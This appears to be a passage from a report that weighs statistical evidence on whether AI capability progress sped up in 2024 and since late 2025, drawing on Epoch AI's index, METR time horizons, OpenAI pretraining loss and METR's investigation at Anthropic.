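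They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies have changed how often they release models. When releases become more frequent, the recent period contributes more points and has more influence on the fit. One version avoids this by drawing a straight line between successive records and reading off a value for every day. The researchers also left out individual scores, or short stretches of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would fit best.

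Even this test has trouble detecting a recent bend. A curve fitted to scores from before the bend can't predict it, so the test needs enough scores from afterwards. The separate lines may also have had an unfair advantage, since Epoch AI presumably knew how well reasoning models had done when it chose to split the data that way. Several steepening curves often predicted about as well as the best predictor, so the test is better at rejecting a straight line than at distinguishing a bend from a smooth curve.

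### How much data is enough?

The uncertainty of a fitted rate depends on how much the scores scatter and on how widely the measurements are spread in time:

standard error of the rate = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here σ is the typical scatter of a score around the trend, tᵢ is the date of each measurement in years, and t̄ is the average date. With a scatter of 2 index points and one measurement every quarter, two years of data contain nine measurements. Their squared distances from the average date add up to 3.75, so the standard error is 2/√3.75, or about 1 point a year. Six months of data contain only three measurements, their squared distances add up to 0.125, and the standard error is about 6 points a year.

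Suppose the rate of progress rises from 8 to 15 points a year, and we have two years of quarterly measurements from before the change. The table shows how strong the evidence for the change becomes as time passes. The last column divides the 7-point difference by the combined standard error of the two rates. As in the Laplace test, a value above about 2 is good evidence of acceleration.

| Time since the change | Measurements | Standard error of the new rate | Difference in standard errors |
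|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 months | 4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 years | 9 | 1.0 | 4.8 |

A near doubling of the rate is hard to distinguish from scatter in the data after six months, but obvious after two years. Measuring for longer helps more than measuring more often. Doubling the period at the same frequency cuts the standard error of the estimated rate by roughly 65%, while doubling the number of measurements within the same period cuts it by roughly 30%.

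These figures apply if we know when the change happened and the errors in the scores are independent. We need more data if we have to search for the date, or if successive models err in the same direction because they share a design.

The AlphaGo series falls far short of this. Its four versions give three intervals and two changes of rate. A line with one bend has four parameters, so fitting it would use all four ratings and leave none to test it.

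### How often does the method raise a false alarm?

Ho and colleagues tested the breakpoint method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. The simulated models improved at a constant rate until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then two, four or eight times as fast. New benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. In one example, they simulated 600 models released over ten years and scored each on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks.

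The researchers then estimated each model's capability from the benchmark scores alone, as for the real index. They fitted a line with a bend to the estimates for the best models and counted a speed-up as detected if the slope after the bend was steeper than the slope before it by more than a set factor.

With moderate scatter, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months if all models sped up. Larger accelerations took about as long to detect, but an eightfold increase in scatter made detection take about four times as long. The main results don't include the share of accelerations that the method missed.

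When progress in the simulation never sped up, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the scatter and the period observed. If there were a 20% chance that progress really sped up during the period being studied, only about 40% of the accelerations it reported would be real, even if it caught every real one (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38)). Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

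Epoch AI's popular summary of the work mentions the figure of two to three months but not the false alarms. It notes that a real acceleration may be gradual, whereas the simulations tested only a sudden change.

Detection was quicker in the example simulation than in the table above, where a clear result took about a year, because the simulation had more data, less scatter and a looser threshold. It had about 60 new models a year instead of four measurements, and its scatter was equivalent to about 1.2 points on Epoch AI's index instead of 2. The method also accepted far more false alarms than a threshold of two standard errors would.

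### What else the data must include

Even a long series can mislead if researchers choose the tests after seeing the results. They should fix the tasks in advance and keep using them, or at least keep enough old tasks to link each new set to the previous one. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) recommends widely used benchmarks with five or more years of data and scores fine enough to show small changes. Few benchmarks last that long, and longer-running measures still need an interval scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

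Evidence of acceleration depends on the earlier period used for comparison as much as on the recent one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the speedup could be a return to the normal rate, as with the plateau in computer Go before AlphaGo. Comparing the recent rate with those of several earlier periods would show whether this was the case.

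Researchers also need to know when developers finished each model, not just when they released it. Suppose a company finishes three models four months apart, each 5 points better than the last, a rate of 15 points a year. If it holds the first back for six months, the second for four and the third for two, the releases are only two months apart, and progress appears to run at 30 points a year. Few outsiders know when models were finished, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months in which Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, taken from METR's report.

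Leaving out unreleased models can also make it hard to tell a one-time jump in capabilities from a change in the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and the rate of progress had not changed, but that adding the company's newer internal models made this view much harder to defend.

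Finally, we need records of the inputs, such as training compute, spending and the number of researchers. These help to explain why capability accelerated and whether the faster rate can last, but they don't establish whether it accelerated in the first place. Anthropic gave METR access to many such records for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat much of the analysis.

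Indirect signs can help when capability data are scarce. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal, but also looks at researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. That price might rise if algorithms were improving rapidly relative to the supply of chips. It could also rise because AI products had gained more customers, so a price rise is weak evidence by itself.

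### What would count for or against acceleration

Evidence for acceleration:

- A steeper trend continues for at least a year and predicts new models better than the old trend does.
- The trend is still steeper on tasks that researchers fixed in advance, using completion dates and including unreleased models.
- Several measures built from different kinds of data bend at about the same time.

Evidence against it:

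- After one large gain, new models improve at the old rate.
- New scores fall back to the old trend line.
- Several years of accurate data leave little room for any change in the rate.

Uninformative:

- One record score or famous first, however impressive.
- A steeper slope over three measurements in six months.
- No sign of a bend in a series too short or too noisy to show one.
- Scores so close to 0% or 100% that they hardly separate one model from the next.

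## Did progress on public tests speed up in 2024, and again since late 2025?

Progress on public tests very probably sped up in 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) went from rising by about 8 points a year to rising by about 15, though part of the change looks like a recovery from an unusually slow 2023. The evidence for another speed-up since late 2025 is much weaker. The index rose at a nearly steady rate until the summer of 2026, and only a few high scores from that autumn suggest a steeper trend.

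### The bend in 2024

For its analysis of December 2025, Epoch AI scored 149 models and fitted a bent line to the 17 that had set a record:

| | Best estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

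Even the low end of the interval is a 30% speedup. The bent line also fits better than a straight one, though searching for the best date for the bend inflates that advantage.

But progress before the bend was far from steady, as some of the record scores show:

| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | 109 (Google's GLaM) | 126 (GPT-4) | 13 |
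| March 2023 to April 2024 | 126 (GPT-4) | 127 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 1 |
| April 2024 to November 2025 | 127 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 154 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 17 |

So the earlier rate of 8 points a year averages a fast period before GPT-4 and a near standstill in the year after it. Progress then sped up more than tenfold compared with that year, but only by about a quarter compared with the period before GPT-4. The size of the speedup depends on which period is used for comparison, as it does in computer Go, where progress plateaued before AlphaGo.

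The rate before GPT-4 is very uncertain, because few benchmarks have scores for models that old. Epoch AI's interval for GLaM, for example, runs from 89 to 116. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions hold without the models from before 2023, but the slow year then makes up most of the baseline. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison in September 2026, starting with GPT-4, the earlier rate was only 6 points a year.

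METR's time horizons also grew more slowly for a while after GPT-4, but then grew faster than they had before the slowdown. On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled about every 6.5 months between a version of GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The doubling time then rose to about 8.5 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and fell to 4.7 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's bent-line fit to this series puts the bend in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. Recovery from a slow year therefore explains some of the 2024 bend, but probably not all of it.

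### Which tests sped up?

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared how well its eight rival curves predicted later scores on four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, with models back to March 2022 | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Questions from school competitions up to research level | Yes |
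| WeirdML V2 index | Programming with five attempts and no outside tools | No sign of it |

Epoch AI calculated the mathematics index by applying the ECI equation to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, so a model's score depends on which questions it got right as well as how many.

Across the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, started at a higher level in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI says it can't estimate the growth rate precisely.

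In the September 2026 data, the trend for reasoning models stood at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and the trend for other models stood at 132.6. This suggests a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

Reasoning models don't explain the whole speed-up. Scores rose by about 11 points a year across the eight record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI gives a lower rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models since GPT-4, but that period includes the standstill of 2023.

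This also helps explain why the December analysis's whole interval for the date of the bend falls before the first reasoning model came out. Ordinary models were already speeding up in the spring of 2024. Epoch AI's method also contributed. It made the two lines meet at the bend, which ruled out a jump in September, so the steeper line had to start earlier to reach the same scores.

WeirdML is the only one of the four measures that gives models so few resources, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't concentrated their recent training on this kind of work. But a speed-up would also have been harder to detect on WeirdML. It has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, and the first curves that Epoch AI fitted to it used scores up to January 2025. If progress on WeirdML sped up in September 2024, those curves would already have included the change, so there would have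 been no later break to detect.

The three positive results also aren't fully independent, because all three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### Did the scale bend instead?

Gregory Lewis, who doubts that any current measure is an interval scale, offers an alternative explanation for the bend in ECI. Newer benchmarks may separate reasoning models more sharply than older benchmarks separated earlier models. If so, the index could have steepened even if the pace of progress did not change.

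ECI has a separate slope for each benchmark but uses the same slope for old and new models. Suppose the same improvement in capability multiplies an older model's odds of a right answer by 2.7 but a reasoning model's odds by 7.4. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, ECI would record a gain of one unit for the older model and two for the reasoning model. Steady progress would then appear to double in speed when reasoning models arrived.

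The speed-up was concentrated in mathematics and programming, which fits this explanation. Reasoning models may have improved on the kinds of questions in these tests without improving as much at other work. But the same pattern would appear if progress really had sped up only in those two fields.

There is also evidence against Lewis's explanation. METR sets the difficulty of its tasks from human working times, so its scale can't stretch in the way he describes, yet growth in the time horizon still sped up. He attributes that speed-up to a kink in METR's scale where models complete about 25% of the tasks, but this doesn't fit the dates well. GPT-4 had already scored 36% on the original tasks in March 2023, more than a year before the speed-up. Ordinary models also improved faster from April 2024, so a scale that stretched only for reasoning models wouldn't fully explain the speed-up.

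The speed-up was smaller on METR's scale, though, at 40% compared with 85% on ECI. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI fitted them to different models and dates, but the difference is consistent with some stretching of the ECI scale.

The most direct test would be to estimate each benchmark's slope twice, once from models released before September 2024 and once from later ones. If the slopes were about the same, the scale held, but if they were much steeper for the later models, Lewis would have a strong case. This only works for the few benchmarks on which both groups score well away from 0% and 100%. Researchers could also rebuild the index from benchmarks that already existed at the start of 2024 and check whether the bend still appears.

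### The index since late 2025

The public index shows little sign that progress sped up again before the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's September analysis covers 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A straight line rising 14 points a year fits their scores closely, with a typical gap of about 1.2 points.

The trend may have sped up after August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. The records rose by about 14 points a year before then and about 17 a year afterwards, but the difference is only a little larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

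OpenAI has measured a similar rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's public scores have risen at almost the same rate as OpenAI's since August 2025, so OpenAI's figure adds little evidence that progress is faster than the public data show.

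No model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5's score on the index between 9 June and the beginning of September, by which time the record was almost 3 points below the trend line. Two much higher records followed, 169 for GPT-6 Astra and then 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November.

Both scores are above the line. The line rose from 165.3 in early September to 167.7 in early November, so GPT-6 Astra's score was between 1 and 4 points above it, which is not unusual. When Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, the line was at 167.9. The model scored 6 points higher, a level the line would reach about five months later.

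Epoch AI also calculated a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time if the trend continues. The upper limit for 9 November is 173.9, almost exactly what Claude Fable 5.2 scored. If the trend hadn't changed, a record would reach that limit about 5% of the time. With two new records to check, the chance that at least one would reach it is closer to 10%.

The index rose by 11.5 points in the five months from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2. That is 27 points a year, almost twice the previous rate. But a rate measured up to a striking new record tends to be high. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025 instead lowers the rate to 19 points a year.

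The scores can also change, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds new results. Between December 2025 and September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro lost about a point and GPT-5.2 gained more than one. The newest models' scores could move further, because these models have fewer results and score well above GPT-5, the higher of the two models whose scores Epoch AI keeps fixed.

A few more records should show which interpretation is right:

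| What happened in autumn 2026 | Expected record in May 2027 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2's score was unusually high, and the old line still holds | 175 |
| The index jumped by 6 points, and the old rate resumed | 181 |
| The rate rose to 27 points a year | 188 |

So far, the public scores fit a one-time jump just as well as a faster rate of progress, and the pattern could also be due to chance. The scores also leave out unreleased models, which thezvi considers important evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic.

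### METR's time horizons since late 2025

METR's published doubling times seem to show a larger change. The average for models from 2019 to early 2025 was about seven months. By 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Most of that change had already happened by 2025. In METR's trend for 2024 and 2025 alone, the time horizon doubled in close to four months. Going from 4 months to 3.6 is a speed-up of about 11%. On these figures, the time horizon has kept growing at roughly the fast rate that began in 2024.

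This agrees fairly well with the index. At Epoch AI's original conversion rate of 5 points per doubling of the horizon, 14 points a year equals a doubling every 4.3 months, and a doubling every 3.6 months equals about 17 points a year.

Measuring a change since late 2025 is difficult because METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. The tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026 METR (2026) therefore increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models, but 31 tasks is still a small sample. If a model completes half of them, the standard error of its success rate is about 9 percentage points. Near 50% success on METR's curve, an error of that size can change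 the estimated time horizon by about 40%.

The horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. It was 12 hours, up from just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. If both estimates are right, the horizon doubled in under two months. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the low end, there was hardly any improvement over Opus 4.5.

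In March 2026, a METR researcher predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that horizons on this kind of software task would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The researcher doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure horizons that long.

The horizons in METR's November update reached up to 27 hours, well short of that forecast. But METR measured them on new and harder tasks, so they don't prove it wrong, and it isn't safe to calculate a trend from the published numbers. If February's 12-hour horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 74 hours by late November. Calculating from the 12-hour and 27-hour figures instead gives a doubling time of about eight months, which would suggest that progress had slowed sharply. A trend is only meaningful if METR has scored the older and newer models on the same tasks. METR also doesn't test every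 release, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so each trend depends on a fairly small number of models.

The estimates of how long people take to do the tasks are uncertain too. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed its tasks with a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were slower than real experts, and fell further behind as the tasks got longer, each true doubling of task length might, for example, be measured as 1.2 doublings. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then really be 4.3 months.

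Even that error wouldn't produce a false bend in the trend if it applied equally to short and long tasks, because the old and new rates would both be 20% too high. It could explain the 2024 speed-up only if it began with tasks of around half an hour, the length the best models reached that autumn, and a later speed-up only if it began with tasks of several hours. The second possibility is more worrying because few people will attempt tasks that long, so each result has more influence.

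Critics also object to the 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that it is a low bar, and that a longer horizon at 50% doesn't show that models have become reliable. He notes that horizons at 80% are much shorter, but Witkin points out that they have grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizons on METR's tasks. Data from real work suggest that the two rates may differ outside METR's tests.

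### Is progress on real work speeding up?

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He bases this on data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own researchers use AI. At OpenAI, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates from ECI and METR's trend are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

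Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards, because researchers sometimes give the AI unclear or impossible tasks and its tools sometimes fail. Part of the remaining gap exists because METR timed skilled outsiders rather than experts in the field. Naam cites an estimate that this could account for as much as a tenfold difference, which still leaves a gap of at least threefold.

In a passage Witkin quotes, METR also lists several ways in which its tasks are easier or tidier than real ones. A computer has to be able to score them, which limits how open-ended they can be and how much judgment they need. They don't involve working with other AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have a penalty for a single mistake. Research at an AI company has all of these difficulties, and it may take weeks to find out whether a decision was right.

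A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend predicts.

The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly support him. They cover two groups of tasks, those that would take a person two to four hours and those that would take four to eight. METR's curve has two unknowns, so two success rates are enough to fit it. The last two rows of the table come from such a fit, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint:

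| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but still fast. At 80% success, the horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, but the October result is close to Naam's.

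The two horizons grew at different rates because success came to depend less on task length. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, but by October it cut them by only 37%. Agents had become much better at long tasks, while their failures on shorter ones had not fallen as much.

One likely reason is that the kind of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If some kinds of work remain difficult at any length, they lower the overall success rate even on short tasks. The 80% horizon would stay short until the agents improved at those kinds of work, and could then lengthen quickly.

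*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that its figures also depend on which tasks people give the agents. Researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks the agents do well and stop assigning the others, which would exaggerate it. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem but are less like real work.

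The OpenAI figures give only one rate of progress, between March and October, with no earlier rate to compare it with. Google has published figures for only one period, which is not enough to calculate a rate. So neither company's data can show whether progress has sped up since late 2025. They do suggest that a trend in METR's horizons is a poor guide to how quickly agents become reliable enough to work unsupervised.

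Epoch AI's tests of real work have the same limitation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A model can therefore set a record on the index and still fall short at an ordinary research job, but only repeated tests on the same tasks would show how quickly that shortfall is shrinking.

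## What do the laboratories' own records show, and is AI causing the speed-up?

The strongest evidence of a speed-up since late 2025 comes from inside Anthropic, which has probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. OpenAI's base models also began to improve much faster in early 2026, partly because they were catching up after a long standstill, while Google DeepMind reported a steady rate of improvement. AI assistance with research probably explains some of Anthropic's speed-up and may now explain most of it. But other causes could produce the same speed-up for a year or two, and most of them would then fade.

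Internal records matter because delayed releases can hide a real speed-up as well as create a false one. Suppose a company finishes four models in months 0, 4, 6 and 8, each 5 points better than the last. It releases the first two immediately, the third after two months and the fourth after four. The public sees a new model every four months, a steady gain of 15 points a year, although the company's internal rate has doubled to 30.

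According to The Indian Express, METR examined three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training in 2026: one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and the staff held around 15 interviews and took no payment. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, and records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become.

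METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared growth before and after October 2025:

| What the comparison covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |

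METR concluded, after considering the interviews and other records, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Infobae notes METR's warning that the index covers work that is easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's team had some disagreements about the result, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

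The smaller speed-up across all developers has several possible explanations. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case their scores are less reliable than Anthropic's. The other companies may also have sped up before October 2025, which would mean their earlier rate was already high.

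A one-time jump explains some of Anthropic's gain but probably not all of it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's family of very large models. Even with the jump, the scores fit better if the line afterwards rises 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's own trend line rises about 29 points a year, which implies a rate of roughly 15 before October 2025. The rate went up in both analyses, but the steeper period had lasted only a year, and nobody has yet tested the faster rate against later models.

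METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier rate of progress. Compute could therefore explain a higher rate only if it had grown faster than before, and METR had the figures to check this. Those figures are not public, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

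According to thezvi, METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, but the public version relies mainly on AECI after Anthropic's redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying that explaining the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". This reason is plausible, but the cuts mean readers have to trust METR's judgment where the data are hardest to interpret. Even with full access, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine the evidence.

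There is one sign that METR was willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report expressed less certainty, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but concluded that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. The 1.97 figure isn't independent support for the later 1.9, because both rest on Anthropic's records of much the same models.

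### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of record on 22 November 2026. Before a language model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

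Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with one bend to these data for METR, leaving out an unreleased model (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI measured all the models on the same text from its own code, so a change of test can't explain the bend.

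Compute growing at a constant percentage rate would not produce this pattern, because the loss curve should then flatten. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of the loss that can still be removed. If the removable loss is 0.40 and each tenfold increase removes a fifth of it, the first increase lowers the loss by 0.08 and the second by only 0.064.

However, the factor of seven depends heavily on a weak baseline. The baseline rate of 0.022 a year averages one large drop with a long period of almost no change. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models released no more than about a year apart, and then hardly changed for almost three years. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2. The loss fell at most about twice as fast in 2026 as it did between GPT-3.5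 and GPT-4.

The measurements have weaknesses too. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and thezvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model of equal skill would have a loss about 0.045 higher, enough to hide real progress in 2024 and make the later bend look sharper. Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small. A model trained on more code would also do better on this test without necessarily being better at anything else.

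By contrast, OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index shows nothing close to a sevenfold speed-up. Progress on it since August 2025 has been only slightly faster than Epoch AI's public trend. The average over that period may understate the recent rate, because it includes half a year before the loss began to fall quickly.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

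In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. Research tends to get harder as the easier improvements run out, and AI may have kept progress at a rate that people alone could no longer have managed. Progress may also have sped up after October. The interview included no new measurements, so the steady index remains the better evidence.

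The steady index is also evidence against the idea that heavy use of coding agents automatically doubles the pace of AI research. If it did, Google DeepMind should have seen a doubling too, unless its agents were much worse than Anthropic's or its researchers used them differently.

### Reinforcement learning, starting from a low base

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan stresses that this stage does not affect the pretraining loss. Large gains in capability can therefore occur while the loss stands still, as they did at OpenAI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, singles out the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists more of Kaplan's comparisons:

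| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, yet o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Companies could increase reinforcement learning quickly at first because they had been doing so little of it. Suppose a company's total training compute triples every year, and the share it spends on reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 10% to 50% and then stays there. Compute for reinforcement learning grows 30-fold in the first year, 15-fold in the second and threefold in the third. Once the share stops rising, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute. If scaling up reinforcement learning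 is causing the speed-up, progress should therefore be faster for a few years and then slow down, unless researchers also find better ways to use it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes that METR's result reflects one speed-up at each company, rather than two across the industry that brought it to four times the original rate. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's own twofold speed-up came in late 2025 and is also visible in the public index. On this account, Anthropic overtook OpenAI partly because it had already been improving slightly faster before its speed-up. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since agents were not good enough in 2024. If both speed-ups have the same cause, coding agents are not needed to explain Anthropic's either.

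This explanation fits the size and start date of Anthropic's speed-up. It also fits METR's lower figure for all developers, because companies that had sped up earlier would show a smaller change in pace after October 2025. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role at first.

Its finding about compute doesn't settle the matter, because total training compute can grow steadily while a rising share goes to reinforcement learning. METR had separate figures for the different kinds of training, but outsiders can't check how it interpreted them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their compute, which would help.

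Reinforcement learning alone can't explain OpenAI's faster fall in pretraining loss, because pretraining happens before reinforcement learning begins. If reinforcement learning were the only cause, the speed-up should also fade, but it hasn't yet. The public record kept rising at about the same rate for almost two years after the first reasoning models, so either the growth from a low base has lasted a long time or something else has since sustained the rate.

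### Better methods and more compute

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, but that doesn't show whether the gains are arriving faster. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year, so a training run could do what would have taken six times as much compute a year earlier. If efficiency improves sixfold again the next year, methods are contributing at a constant rate. To contribute twice as fast, they would have to improve efficiency 36-fold in a year, which is two years of sixfold gains multiplied together.

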